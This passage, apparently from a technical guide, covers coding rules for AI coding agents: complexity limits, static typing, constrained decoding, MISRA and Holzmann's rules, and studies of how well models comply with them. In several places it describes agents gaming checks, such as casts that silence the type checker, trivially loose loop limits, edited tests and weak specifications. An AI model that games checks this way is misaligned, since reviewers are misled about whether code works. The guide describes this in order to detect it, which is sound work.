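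Each developer used a different kind of prompt for each snippet. For one, the developer wrote the prompt. For another, Copilot received the same prompt for every developer, which described the reader as struggling in every respect. For the third, the prompt described only the difficulties that an eye tracker had detected while that developer was reading.

| Prompt | Average gain in correct answers (out of 2) | Average cognitive complexity of the new code | Average readability rank (1 = best) |
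|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the developer | 0.56 | 14.0 | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 1.32 | 10.8 | 1.96 |
| Based on eye tracking | 1.44 | 9.6 | 1.44 |

Some of these gains may be due to practice, because no group reread unchanged code and the questions were the same both times. But practice can't easily explain the differences between the prompts, since developers in all three conditions had a second look.

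The first row matters most to anyone setting a complexity limit. The developers' own prompts cut cognitive complexity by about two thirds on average, to just under the usual limit of 15, but improved understanding much less than the other two prompts did. Elfares and colleagues report a significant gain in correct answers over the messy code only for the fixed prompt and the eye-tracking prompt. Complexity scores after the developers' own prompts varied widely, so some of that code was still well above 15. The experiment also started from code that was bad in many ways at once, which left plenty of room for improvement, so it can't show whether readers benefit when an agent splits a reasonably tidy function to bring its complexity from 17 to 10.

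### Testing a rule on a dozen functions

A team can answer that question for its own code by checking about a dozen functions that an agent rewrote to get under the limit. The team should pick them at random from recent changes and keep the earlier version of each. Four checks are enough, and the first three need little human time.

The team should check correctness first, because code often looks simpler when it does less. They should run the tests as they stood before the change, in case the agent edited them, and then give both versions of the code the same inputs and compare the outputs. A rewrite that changes the behavior fails, however well it scores for clarity. Inputs from real use are best, along with some invalid ones, since a missing safety check may show up only when something goes wrong.

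Next, the team compares both versions on measures that the agent had no reason to improve. If the rule limits cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and erosion are poor choices, because splitting a function lowers them too. Better measures are the total number of branches, duplicated lines, arguments per function, and the number of functions a reader has to open to follow one case from start to finish. Kadam also advises reporting scores both for all the code and for the code that works.

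The merge-back test can be simpler than the one Chapados and colleagues used. It needs to cover only helpers that the rewrite introduced and that one place calls. For cyclomatic complexity, nobody has to move any code:

merged complexity = caller's complexity + the sum of (each helper's complexity − 1)

For `handle_order`, this gives 1 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 24, the same as before the split, so the agent didn't simplify the logic. If it had also replaced some nested conditions with a lookup table and 12 decision points remained, the merged complexity would be 13. Cognitive complexity can't be added up this way because it also depends on nesting, so the team has to paste the helpers back into the function before scoring it. A change that doesn't lower the merged score can still be accepted, but its whole benefit then depends on the helpers' names and boundaries, so someone should review them.

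The last check is a timed reading test with two developers who neither wrote nor reviewed the code:

| | Functions 1 to 6 | Functions 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | old version | new version |
| Developer B | new version | old version |

Nobody reads the same function twice, so practice can't favor the new version. If A is generally faster than B, A's speed helps the old version in the first six functions and the new version in the other six.

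Both versions should get the same questions, and these should be about the behavior of the whole original function, because a question about one small helper would be easier after any split, good or bad. For `handle_order`, the team might ask what the function returns for an overseas order with an expired discount, and which line to change so that shipping is free above a certain price. For each function, the version whose reader answered correctly wins. If both readers were right, the version with the faster reader wins, and if both were wrong, the team leaves the function out of the count.

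If the two versions were equally clear, the new one would win 10 or more of 12 comparisons only about 2% of the time (79 of 4,096 outcomes), so that result is good evidence that the rewrites help. Nine or more wins would happen by chance about 7% of the time, which is weaker evidence. A result near six means that the team needs to test more functions or has found no benefit. If the new versions keep failing to win, the limit is causing work without helping the people it is meant for. The team can then raise the limit, or change the linter's message so that the agent removes decisions before it creates helpers, and test another dozen functions.

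## Requiring static types

A complexity limit covers the order of a program's steps, while rules about types cover some aspects of the values those steps work on. A type is a kind of value, such as a number, a piece of text or a customer record, and a type annotation names the expected type in the code. Statically typed languages such as Java have a built-in type checker. In dynamically typed languages such as JavaScript and Python, a value of the wrong type is usually detected only when the program reaches it, if at all. TypeScript adds type annotations to JavaScript.

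### What an annotation adds

This JavaScript function has no types:

```javascript
function roomPrice(booking, season) {
  const price = booking.nights * booking.rate;
  return season === "high" ? price * 1.5 : price;
}
```

Anyone who wants to call it has to know what a booking contains and how to write a season. The body shows that a booking has `nights` and a `rate`, but it mentions only one season. The others could be "low", "off-peak" or the number of a month. Loose types barely help:

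```typescript
function roomPrice(booking: any, season: string): any
```

In TypeScript, `any` switches off checking for a value, and `string` allows every possible text. With precise types, the function starts like this:

```typescript
type Season = "low" | "high";
type Booking = { nights: number; rate: number };

function roomPrice(booking: Booking, season: Season): number
```

Now a reader can call the function without looking at its body. The type checker also rules out more mistakes:

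| Call | No types | Loose types | Precise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| `roomPrice(booking, 7)` | charges the low-season price | error before running | error before running |
| `roomPrice(booking, "High")` | charges the low-season price | charges the low-season price | error before running |
| `roomPrice({ nights: 3 }, "high")` | returns "not a number" | returns "not a number" | error before running |
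| `roomPrice(booking, "low")` in August | charges the low-season price | charges the low-season price | charges the low-season price |

Type checking can't catch the error in the last row, because "Low" is a valid season, just the wrong one. Similarly, `rate: number` doesn't specify whether the rate is in euros or cents. In the loose version, `any` also spreads to the calling code. Because the function returns `any`, the checker accepts code that treats the price as a date.

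### Experiments with programmers

In *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2013), 33 people, mostly students, solved nine tasks in Java and in Groovy, which the researchers used as Java without type annotations. Both versions of the program had the same structure and about 1,300 lines, but the names made one look like a video game and the other like an email program. About half started with Java and the rest with Groovy.

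In the table, "unfamiliar classes" are parts of the program that participants had to find and use without documentation. A semantic error is one that types can't reveal, such as a missing step.

| Task | Average minutes, Java | Average minutes, Groovy | Faster language for people who started with Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use 2 unfamiliar classes | 9 | 14 | no clear difference |
| Use 4 unfamiliar classes | 13 | 11 | Groovy |
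| Use 6 unfamiliar classes | 14 | 20 | no clear difference |
| Use 8 unfamiliar classes | 14 | 17 | no clear difference |
| Use 12 unfamiliar classes | 12 | 19 | Java |
| Fix a type error | 4 | 15 | Java |
| Fix a type error far from where the program fails | 2 | 14 | Java |
| Fix a semantic error | 19 | 14 | Groovy |
| Fix another semantic error | 8 | 7 | Groovy |

Hanenberg and colleagues conclude that static types helped in six of the nine tasks. People who started with Groovy were faster with Java every time, but they had already done each task once in Groovy. The last column is a harder test for Java because it covers people who started with Java, so practice favored Groovy. They were still faster with Java on three tasks, the two with type errors and the one with 12 classes. For the tasks with 2, 6 and 8 classes, the evidence that static types helped comes only from the group whose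 practice favored Java.

The benefit disappeared for semantic errors and for the task with four classes. In those tasks, each group was faster with whichever language it used second, which suggests a practice effect. The setup also helped Java because the researchers had removed hints about types from variable names. In ordinary Groovy code, such hints might make up for some of the missing annotations.

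*How Do API Documentation and Static Typing Affect API Usability?* (Endrikat, Hanenberg and colleagues, 2014) tested whether documentation makes static types less necessary. In the study, 25 students worked on one long task in Dart, where type annotations are optional. They had to set up a delivery using an unfamiliar library of about 2,000 lines.

| Average minutes | With documentation | Without documentation |
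|---|---|---|
| With static types | 64 | 118 |
| Without static types | 137 | 146 |

Static types saved between 15 and 89 minutes (95% confidence interval). The effect of documentation fell just short of significance, partly because students spent time reading it, about 10 minutes with types and 25 without. Endrikat and colleagues write that types and documentation seem to reinforce each other. The averages fit this, but the test for a combined effect wasn't significant, and each group had only six or seven people.

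Other experiments found less benefit from static types. In 2010, Hanenberg had 49 students write a scanner, which splits text into its basic units, and a parser, which works out how those units fit together. The students worked for an average of 27 hours in a language he had designed for the experiment, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems* (2012). Static types made no difference to the parser, and students finished the scanner faster without them. The students didn't have to find their way around someone else's code. In another experiment, with 27 participants, type casts (code that tells the type checker to treat a value as another type) slowed people down on trivial tasks but not on longer ones.

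Lutz Prechelt and Walter Tichy tested the effect of type checking separately from that of annotations. All 34 participants had annotations and documentation, but only one of the two C compilers checked the values passed to functions. The checks saved significant time in one of two tasks. The Shape of Code's *evidence for the benefits of strong typing where is it* (2014) puts the slowdown without checks at around 10%, about a fifth of the variation between participants.

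Spiza and Hanenberg (2014) found in *Type names without static type checking already improve the usability of APIs* that unchecked annotations help people use a library, as long as the type names are correct. This condition matters when agents write the annotations. A type checker can't make a name like `Booking` meaningful, but it can catch many cases where the annotation no longer matches the code.

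Reviewers of AI-written code resemble the participants who benefited most, since they often have to work out how unfamiliar parts fit together. But nobody in these experiments reviewed code, and Hanenberg's and Endrikat's participants used simple editors. Modern editors find definitions faster, which could make the benefit of types smaller today, but they do so more reliably when the code has types, which could make it larger.

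### How many bugs a type checker catches

*Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks* (2026) cites a 2017 study of real bugs in JavaScript projects, which found that the type checkers Flow and TypeScript could detect about 15% of them. The study excludes mistakes that programmers fixed before anyone recorded a bug, which a type checker might have pointed out sooner.

Comparisons of whole projects are harder to interpret. *To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) compared JavaScript and TypeScript applications on GitHub and found better code quality and legibility in the TypeScript applications. However, teams that choose TypeScript may also be more careful in other ways. Bogner and Merkel describe earlier research on static typing as inconclusive.

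### Restricting the model while it writes

An agent can run the type checker on finished code and fix the errors it reports. Type-constrained decoding is meant to prevent those errors while the model is writing. Mündler, He and colleagues built a version for TypeScript in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), after finding that 94% of the compilation errors in code from six open-weight models were type errors. The other 6% were syntax errors, which older grammar constraints can prevent.

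With type constraints, every token (one of the small fragments in which a model writes) goes through these steps:

1. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token.
2. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities.
3. A checking program decides whether the code so far, plus this token, can still become a complete program without type errors.
4. If it can't, the software sets the token's probability to zero and draws again.
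5. If it can, the software adds the token, and the process starts over. The model may stop only when the program is complete and free of type errors.

An ordinary type checker can't do step 3, because it would reject every unfinished program. In one of the paper's examples, the model has turned a text into a number called `num` and has written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects text. Five continuations show what each kind of restriction allows:

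| Next piece of code | Grammar only | Grammar and types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | no | no | The bracket is still open. |
| `ber` | yes | no | The program has no variable called `number`. |
| `()` | yes | no | `num` is a number, so the program can't call it like a function. |
| `, 10` | yes | no | `parseInt` would get a number instead of text. |
| `.toString()` | yes | yes | This turns the number into text. |

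Without constraints, the model CodeLlama 34B generated `, 10`, and the program didn't compile. To find the valid continuation, the checking program searches a graph whose points are types and whose connections are operations that lead from one type to another. It starts at "number" and looks for a path to "text".

Mündler and colleagues tested the method on short programming problems. When the models wrote solutions from scratch, compilation errors fell by 74.8% on the HumanEval problems and by 56.0% on the MBPP problems. Perfectly enforcing grammar alone would have prevented 9.0% and 4.8% of these errors, respectively. The number of correct solutions rose by only 3.5%, because most wrong programs were wrong for other reasons. Generation took 39% to 52% longer.

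If a model's first attempt compiled, the researchers kept it. Otherwise, they generated a new solution with the constraints. They used the constraints only as a fallback because their checking program covers just part of TypeScript.

### Why the restriction can make code worse

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, used the same software and the same six models but applied the constraints to every attempt. Unconstrained models solved more problems in nearly every setting. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval solutions that passed all tests at the lowest randomness setting:

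| Model | With type constraints | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.0 | 35.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3 | 82.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.0 | 74.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 46.5 | 50.3 |

The researchers attribute the loss to a checking program that rejects valid code. In one problem, a model began to call a helper function, `isPalindrome`, that it would have defined further down. TypeScript allows this but the checking program doesn't, so it blocked the name after `is`, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that does something else. The resulting code compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time. Of 4,231 programs by Gemma 2 2B that compiled without constraints, the checking program would have rejected 982, or 23%.

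To test the explanation, Biagiola and colleagues used a checker that accepts the full grammar of TOML, a simple format for configuration files. With the checker, exact matches with the reference answer rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. A newer model with 80 billion parameters stayed at 62.5%, since it rarely made grammar mistakes anyway. When the researchers then forbade the usual, harmless space before an equals sign, the newer model's exact matches fell to 1.9%.

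The two papers' findings are compatible. Constraints help as a second attempt after a type error, and they hurt when an incomplete checker interferes with code that was fine. They also help less as models improve. In Biagiola's data, 98.1% of Qwen's unconstrained HumanEval programs compiled, but only 82.3% were correct. About 11% of its wrong answers (1.9 of 17.7 points) therefore failed to compile, and the rest had no error that a compiler could report. For Gemma 2 2B, about 13% of wrong answers failed to compile.

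Constrained decoding also requires control over how the model picks tokens, which most teams using a company's agent don't have. They can instead let the agent run the type checker and correct its code. In Mündler's experiment, Qwen2.5 32B got one unconstrained attempt to repair each of 292 HumanEval programs that hadn't compiled. Of its repairs, 88% compiled, but only 65% passed the tests. An agent can make more attempts and also run the tests. There is little direct evidence on whether agents do better in typed languages, since the models in both studies wrote short functions without tools.

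### How an agent can pass the check without precise types

An agent whose task is to remove a type error has two kinds of solution. Suppose a web form supplies the season as text, and the checker complains because `roomPrice` accepts only "low" and "high":

```typescript
// Silences the type checker
roomPrice(booking, season as Season);

// Deals with other values
if (season !== "low" && season !== "high") {
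  throw new Error("Unknown season: " + season);
}
roomPrice(booking, season);
```

The cast `as Season` changes nothing when the program runs, so "High" still leads to the low-season price. The cast is worse than no annotation, because a reader will assume that something has checked the value. Checking the value at runtime adds two decision points under McCabe's count, while the cast adds none, so a complexity limit can push an agent toward the cast. A team can avoid this conflict by having one small function check each form when it arrives, so the rest of the program can rely on the types.

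Suppressing a type error is sometimes justified. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add types to old JavaScript projects that may have no tests. When an agent can't fix an error without changing what the program does, it inserts the comment `@ts-expect-error`, which tells the type checker to accept an error on the next line. The comment either marks a real bug for a person to review or explains that the code is valid but can't be typed as written. After each edit, a script converts the code to plain JavaScript and warns the agent if the result differs from the original.

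That comparison is a good safeguard, because adding an annotation shouldn't change the program. But it can't detect wrong or vague annotations, because the conversion removes them.

### Detecting escapes

A text search finds many escapes, but some don't appear in the text. For example, TypeScript's `JSON.parse`, which reads data from outside the program, returns `any` even when no one has written `any` in the code. The table lists common escapes and existing checks for them. The ESLint rules come from typescript-eslint, an add-on for TypeScript, and mypy is a type checker for Python.

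| Escape | What it hides | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| `any` in an annotation | errors involving that value | ESLint rule `no-explicit-any` |
| a parameter without an annotation | the same, if TypeScript can't infer a type | compiler option `noImplicitAny` |
| `any` from a library or outside data | the same, with nothing visible in the code | ESLint rules beginning with `no-unsafe-` |
| a cast with `as` | a mismatch between the stated and the real type | ESLint rule `consistent-type-assertions`, set to forbid casts |
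| `@ts-ignore` or `@ts-nocheck` | type errors on the next line, or in the whole file | ESLint rule `ban-ts-comment` |
| `Any` in Python | errors involving that value | mypy option `--disallow-any-explicit` |
| a Python function without annotations | by default, errors in its body | mypy option `--disallow-untyped-defs` |
| `# type: ignore` in Python | type errors on that line | text search, plus mypy's `--warn-unused-ignores` for comments no longer needed |

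Where an exception is needed, `@ts-expect-error` is better than `@ts-ignore`, because the type checker reports the comment once the error it suppresses is gone. For an old program, the team can count the escapes in each file and block any change that raises a count, just as a snapshot freezes old complexity scores. The type checker's settings need the same protection as the linter's, because turning off TypeScript's `strict` option weakens many checks at once.

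None of these tools flags types that are legal but uninformative. An agent told to avoid `any` can declare a booking as `Record<string, number>`, meaning any collection of named numbers, and leave the season as `string`. These types pass every check in the table but give the reader little more information than the untyped version. For important functions, a reviewer can try to write a correct call using only the first line and the types it names. With the precise version, writing `roomPrice({ nights: 3, rate: 80 }, "high")` takes a few seconds. If the reviewer has to read the body to find out what to pass in, the types need more work.

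## Restricting the programming language

A language subset is a programming language with some of its features forbidden to prevent mistakes. Each forbidden feature reduces what a program might do, so readers and checking tools have fewer possibilities to consider. In C, for example, a setting can include or drop lines of code before the program is compiled. Ten such settings allow up to 2^10 = 1,024 versions of one program, each of which a team would have to test.

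### The Power of Ten, MISRA C and SPARK

That example comes from Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), who published ten rules for safety-critical C code in 2006. Holzmann argues in *The Power of Ten* that most coding standards contain well over a hundred rules and have little effect on what developers write. His set is small enough to remember and specific enough for a tool to check.

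| Rule | Main reason |
|---|---|
| 1. No `goto` jumps and no recursion (functions that call themselves) | Tools can trace every chain of calls. |
| 2. A fixed limit on every loop, which a tool can prove | The program can't get stuck. |
| 3. No requests for memory after start-up | Memory use is known in advance. |
| 4. Functions of about 60 lines at most | Each fits on one printed page. |
| 5. On average, two or more assertions per function (checks for conditions that should never occur) | They reveal faults early. |
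| 6. Data visible only where the code needs it | Fewer places could have caused a wrong value. |
| 7. A check on every returned value and every argument | Errors don't go unnoticed. |
| 8. Very limited use of C's preprocessor, which rewrites code before compilation | Readers and tools see the real code. |
| 9. Simple pointers (memory addresses) only | Tools can follow the data. |
| 10. No warnings from the compiler or from daily static analysis | Real problems don't get lost among ignored warnings. |

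MISRA C began in the British car industry in 1998 and later spread to other safety-critical fields. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2021), in *A Rationale-Based Classification*, count 175 MISRA C guidelines. Many are narrower than Holzmann's, such as rules about converting between number types.

SPARK is a subset of Ada, a language used in aviation and train control. Programmers state what a function requires and what it guarantees, and the tool GNATprove tries to prove the guarantee for every permitted input. For a function that subtracts *y* from *x*, they might require *x* > *y* and guarantee a positive result.

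### Three rules in code

The following C code stores a delivery route as a chain of stops. Each stop contains the address of the next one, and the last contains `NULL`, meaning no address. Counting the stops with recursion breaks Holzmann's first rule:

```c
/* Breaks rule 1 */
int count_stops(const struct stop *s) {
  if (s == NULL) {
    return 0;
  }
  return 1 + count_stops(s->next);
}

/* Follows rule 1 */
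int count_stops(const struct stop *s) {
  int count = 0;
  while (s != NULL) {
    count = count + 1;
    s = s->next;
  }
  return count;
}
```

Every unfinished call takes up memory, so a very long route could crash the recursive version. If a program has no recursion, a tool can calculate the most memory its calls will ever need. But banning recursion often makes code harder to follow when data branches, as with folders inside folders, because a loop has to keep its own list of folders still to visit.

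The loop above breaks rule 2. If a bug makes the last stop point back to the first, it never ends. This version follows the rule:

```c
/* Follows rule 2 */
int count_stops(const struct stop *s) {
  int count = 0;
  while (s != NULL && count < MAX_STOPS) {
    count = count + 1;
    s = s->next;
  }
  return (s == NULL) ? count : -1;
}
```

It always finishes, and returns −1 if the route is circular or too long. But someone has to choose `MAX_STOPS`, and all code that calls the function has to handle −1.

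Rule 3 concerns memory that a program requests while running, which C programs do with `malloc`:

```c
/* Breaks rule 3 if called after start-up */
struct stop *new_stop(void) {
  return malloc(sizeof(struct stop));
}

/* Follows rule 3 */
static struct stop pool[MAX_STOPS];
static int used = 0;

struct stop *new_stop(void) {
  if (used == MAX_STOPS) {
    return NULL;
  }
  used = used + 1;
  return &pool[used - 1];
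}
```

The second version reserves a fixed amount of memory before the program starts its work, which avoids the unpredictable delays that `malloc` can cause. But it takes up the maximum even when there are few stops. It also never reuses the space of a deleted stop, so it can run out of space partway through the day and return `NULL`, which the calling code has to handle. Adding reuse would mean writing a small replacement for `malloc`, which could have the same bugs while hiding them from tools that look for misuse of `malloc`.

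An agent can obey these rules without achieving their purpose. For example, a loop limit of two billion passes the check but gives little protection. Holzmann anticipated this problem for assertions. His rule treats an assertion as a violation if a tool can prove it will always hold, so adding `assert(true)` doesn't help.

### Which rules point to faults

Holzmann's evidence comes from experience at JPL, where developers were reluctant at first but often found that the rules made code clearer and easier to analyze. Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen looked for quantitative evidence at the chip maker NXP. In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2008), they checked 214 versions of the software for a small device that receives television on phones. The developers hadn't followed a coding standard, so violations of the 2004 edition of MISRA C remained in the code. For each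 rule, Boogerd and Moonen calculated what share of the violations were on lines that someone later changed or deleted to fix a fault. About 17% of all lines were later changed or deleted for that reason, so a useful rule should have more than 17% of its violations on such lines.

| Rule in MISRA C:2004 | Violations | Share on lines involved in a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement must have an effect (14.2) | 258 | 26% |
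| No bit operations on numbers that can be negative (12.7) | 91 | 24% |
| No `++` or `--` mixed with other operators (12.13) | 36 | 28% |
| Only one exit from each function (14.7) | 402 | 2% |
| No requests for memory while running (20.4) | 44 | 0% |

Of the 72 rules that the code broke, only nine located faults significantly better than picking lines at random, and 29 never located one. Nine may be an overcount, because four of those rules had only two violations each, with one of the two on a fixed line. Two randomly chosen lines would include at least one fixed line 31% of the time (1 − 0.83²). The first rule in the table has the strongest evidence.

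Boogerd and Moonen warn that complying with the whole standard might have made the software less reliable, because every edit can introduce a new fault. If that happens in 15% of edits, as an older study found, correcting violations of 61 of the 72 rules would have done more harm than good. This argument is weaker when an agent follows the rules from the start, since there is no working code to break.

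*Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009) repeated the study on a larger NXP television component. Ten rules predicted where faults were. The checker flagged 30% of all lines, and one rule accounted for 83% of the violations.

In *The MISRA C Coding Standard*, Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2019) defend MISRA C as a tool for "Error Prevention, Not Bug Finding". In a consumer device, 44 violations of its ban on dynamic memory allocation caused no recorded fault, but the ban exists to prevent rare failures that could be disastrous in a car or an aircraft. That defense is harder to make for the rule of one exit per function, which Holzmann left out because returning early on an error is sometimes simpler. None of these studies tested whether people understood the code better.

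### How well models follow a subset

In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for C++ code that calculates checksums, which detect errors in transmitted data. Umer specified that the code must be "100% compliant" with MISRA C++, the C++ counterpart to MISRA C, and then checked it with a static analysis tool.

| Chatbot | Lines | Violations | Different rules broken | Did it compile? |
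|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | 8 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | 4 | no |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | 9 | yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | 14 | yes, with warnings |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | 9 | yes, with warnings |

None of the programs complied, and the one with the fewest violations didn't compile. The totals overstate the problem, though, because twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line of test data, and its checksum functions contained only one violation of a mandatory rule. Each chatbot also had only one attempt at one small program.

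Umer then gave some of the chatbots a violation to fix, along with the rule and the code. ChatGPT fixed its violation. DeepSeek marked one parameter as unchangeable, as asked, and called the function compliant, but left another parameter that broke the same rule. Gemini removed an early exit by storing the result in a variable until the end. It also added simplified stand-ins for the checksum functions, one of which it labeled non-standard, and pasting in the whole reply would have replaced the real functions with them.

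Security research has tested feedback more systematically. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (2026), models repaired C code using tool reports. A score that combines successful compilation with security findings rose from 10.9% to 73.4% for CodeLlama and from 65.4% to 80.6% for DeepSeek Coder. The most common remaining weakness was unchecked return values. Holzmann suspected that developers break his rule on this most often.

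*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested three models on Python code. When a checker raised an alert, the software undid the latest step and gave the model the finding before generation continued. This helped most with rules that have a local fix. Two of the three models often failed when a fix required restructuring. When an alert contradicted the task, models tended to satisfy the checker and break the program. Adding a missing number conversion is a local fix, but replacing recursion or `malloc` usually isn't, so Holzmann's first three rules are probably among the hardest to apply to code that is already written.

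SPARK gives a stronger guarantee, because code that passes has a proof behind it. Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, removed some of the annotations that GNATprove needs from 16 finished programs, which produced 71 test cases. GPT-4o had to restore them without changing what the code does. It got up to 12 attempts per case, divided in different ways:

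| Attempts at a time | Rounds with GNATprove's messages | Cases proved (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 1 | 24 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 18 |

Across all five settings, the model solved 36 cases (50.7%). One or two rounds of feedback helped a little, but five rounds did worse than 12 fresh attempts. When repeated, the two best settings solved 26 and 25 cases, so small differences may be due to chance. Fresh attempts were also hard to beat in Kadam's linter experiment.

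The proof shows only that the code meets the specifications in its annotations. An agent that also writes the specifications can make them so weak that any code meets them. A person therefore has to read the specifications, though they are often shorter than the code.

### Rules for people and rules for models

People forget to check return values or skip the checks because they are tedious. Tedium doesn't affect an agent, but its model learned from ordinary code, most of which ignores MISRA and allocates memory freely. The model may therefore write code like the average programmer's, even when the prompt tells it to follow stricter rules.

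Whether a rule suits an agent depends on the reason for the rule. A fixed loop limit makes it possible to prove that the loop ends, whether a person or an agent wrote it. A rule against a common human mistake is useful only if the agent makes the same mistake, which a team can find out by running the checker on code the agent wrote without the rule. Rules that make code easier to read apply as long as people read it.

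MISRA itself makes such a distinction. Its 2023 edition has separate requirement levels for automatically generated code, and an extra category for readability, according to MathWorks, which sells code generators. These levels suit conventional generators, which translate a design into code by fixed procedures. Code from an agent needs the levels for handwritten code, because an agent can make new mistakes each time and people may have to edit the result.

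### Languages designed for models

Some developers have gone further and designed languages for models to write. Anka, a language for transforming tables of data, has one way to write each operation and requires a name for every intermediate result. Al Mazrouei (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a guide to Anka of about 100 lines and compared its results in Anka and Python. Haiku solved 95.8% of tasks in Anka and 91.2% in Python. On ten tasks with several steps, it solved 100% in Anka and 60% in Python. On ten tasks with complicated logic, it solved 90% in Anka and 100% in Python.

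The overall averages match only the 80 tasks with published results by category. The other 20 tasks were designed to trigger common errors. Reusing variable names caused 42% of the Python errors, and a linter rule might prevent this without a new language. Al Mazrouei didn't test whether people find Anka readable.

The Vera language has no variable names, because models often confuse them. Each function must state its requirements and guarantees, and the compiler tries to prove them. In tests by Vera's developer, with one run per model, the strongest models solved an average of 93% of problems in Vera and the same share in Python. The missing names make the code harder for people to read. Vera's introductory example is the function `safe_divide`, whose body is `@Int.0 / @Int.1`. `@Int.0` refers to the most recent integer value, so `safe_divide(10, 2)` divides 2 by 10.

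Valid syntax is weak evidence that a program works. *DSL-Bench* (2026), which tests models on specialized languages, found a large gap between how often generated code was syntactically valid and how often it worked, and results varied more by language than by model. Code review is another reason for teams to be careful with new languages. *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (Ploeh blog, 2026) recommends a language that the reviewers already know.

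### Choosing a subset

A team can build a subset from a familiar language in five steps:

1. List the failures that matter, such as running out of memory or getting stuck, and choose rules that prevent them. Write the reason next to each rule. "MISRA requires it" is enough only if a customer or regulator requires MISRA.
2. Drop every rule that the team's tool can't check. Tools differ, so the team should look at what theirs really covers. The checker Klocwork enforces 7 of Holzmann's 10 rules, according to Perforce's *NASA Power of 10*. Of the 221 rules in MISRA C:2023, it enforces 193 and lists 21 that no static tool can enforce, as Klocwork's *MISRA C:2023 enforcement* shows.
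3. Run the checker on existing code and on the agent's unconstrained output. Read about 20 violations of each rule. If fixing them would rarely help anyone, drop the rule.
4. Have the agent fix a sample and run the tests. If the fixes for a rule often break programs, apply it only to new code, and give it to the agent before it starts.
5. Decide who may approve exceptions and how to record them.

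MISRA (2020) has a formal process for exceptions, with a record of each deviation and permits for recurring ones. A smaller team can use a short note:

```text
Rule: no recursion
Place: print_menu in menu.c
Reason: menus contain submenus, and a loop would need its own list
Safeguard: stops with an error below 5 levels
Approved by: R. Okafor, until the menu format changes
```

The safeguard matters most because it has to provide what the rule would have guaranteed. Here, the limit of five levels keeps memory use predictable even though the function calls itself. The agent may draft the note, but a person should approve it.

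## Banning code patterns that people misread

Most rules in a language subset come from engineers' experience with faults, but a team can also choose rules by testing which constructions people misread. An atom of confusion is a small, valid code pattern that experiments show people misread more often than an equivalent form. *Understanding misunderstandings in source code* (Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea, and counts a reader as confused when the reader predicts a program's output incorrectly. In C, for example, `'a' + 5` gives 102 because C stores the letter as the number 97, but a reader might expect "a5".

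### Testing patterns in pairs

The researchers searched winning entries to a contest for the most baffling C program and kept 19 patterns that two of them both found confusing. They wrote 63 short programs containing these patterns, about four lines long on average, and paired each with a version that replaced the pattern and printed the same result. Each of 73 participants read 84 of the 126 programs and wrote down what they thought each one would print.

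For 15 of the 19 patterns, people made significantly more mistakes than with the clearer form. The effect sizes in the table come from the slides for Gopstein and colleagues' talk. An effect of 0.60 means the share of correct answers fell by 60 percentage points. V1, V2 and V3 are variables, and F and G are functions.

| Pattern | Example | Clearer form | Drop in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
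| Unusual number notation | `013` | `11` | 60 |
| Preprocessor line inside a statement | `#define` between two halves of a sum | `#define` above the sum | 47 |
| Assignment as value | `V1 = V2 = 3;` | `V2 = 3; V1 = V2;` | 42 |
| Logic as control flow | `V1 && F();` | `if (V1) { F(); }` | 41 |
| Macro precedence | `#define M 64-1`, then `2*M` | `2*64-1` | 36 |
| Post-increment | `V1 = V2++;` | `V1 = V2; V2 += 1;` | 34 |
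| Type conversion | `(double)(3/2)` | `trunc(3.0/2.0)` | 29 |
| Reversed subscript | `1["abc"]` | `"abc"[1]` | 23 |
| Conditional operator | `V2 = (V1==3) ? 2 : V2;` | `if (V1==3) { V2 = 2; }` | 23 |
| Comma operator | `V3 = (V1+=1, V1);` | `V1 += 1; V3 = V1;` | 23 |
| Pre-increment | `V1 = ++V2;` | `V2 += 1; V1 = V2;` | 16 |
| Operator precedence | `2 - 4 / 2` | `2 - (4 / 2)` | 14 |
| Omitted braces | `if (V1) F(); G();` | `if (V1) { F(); } G();` | 14 |
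| Reused variable | `argc = 7;` | a new variable | 12 |
| Number as condition | `if (4 % 2)` | `if ((4 % 2) != 0)` | 10 |

The first row has the largest effect because C reads a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so `013` means 8 + 3 = 11. Pointer arithmetic, which many programmers consider dangerous, was among the four patterns that made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, 43 people worked out the output of four longer programs from the contest. The researchers had tidied the layout and names in all of them, then removed the atoms from one version of each. People gave up a quarter as often on the versions without atoms and were five times as likely to get the whole output right. Contest programs contain many atoms, so removing them from ordinary code would help less.

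### Two rewrites

In C, an assignment stores a value and also passes it on to the surrounding code. This makes it possible to write two assignments in one line:

```c
double average;
int rounded;

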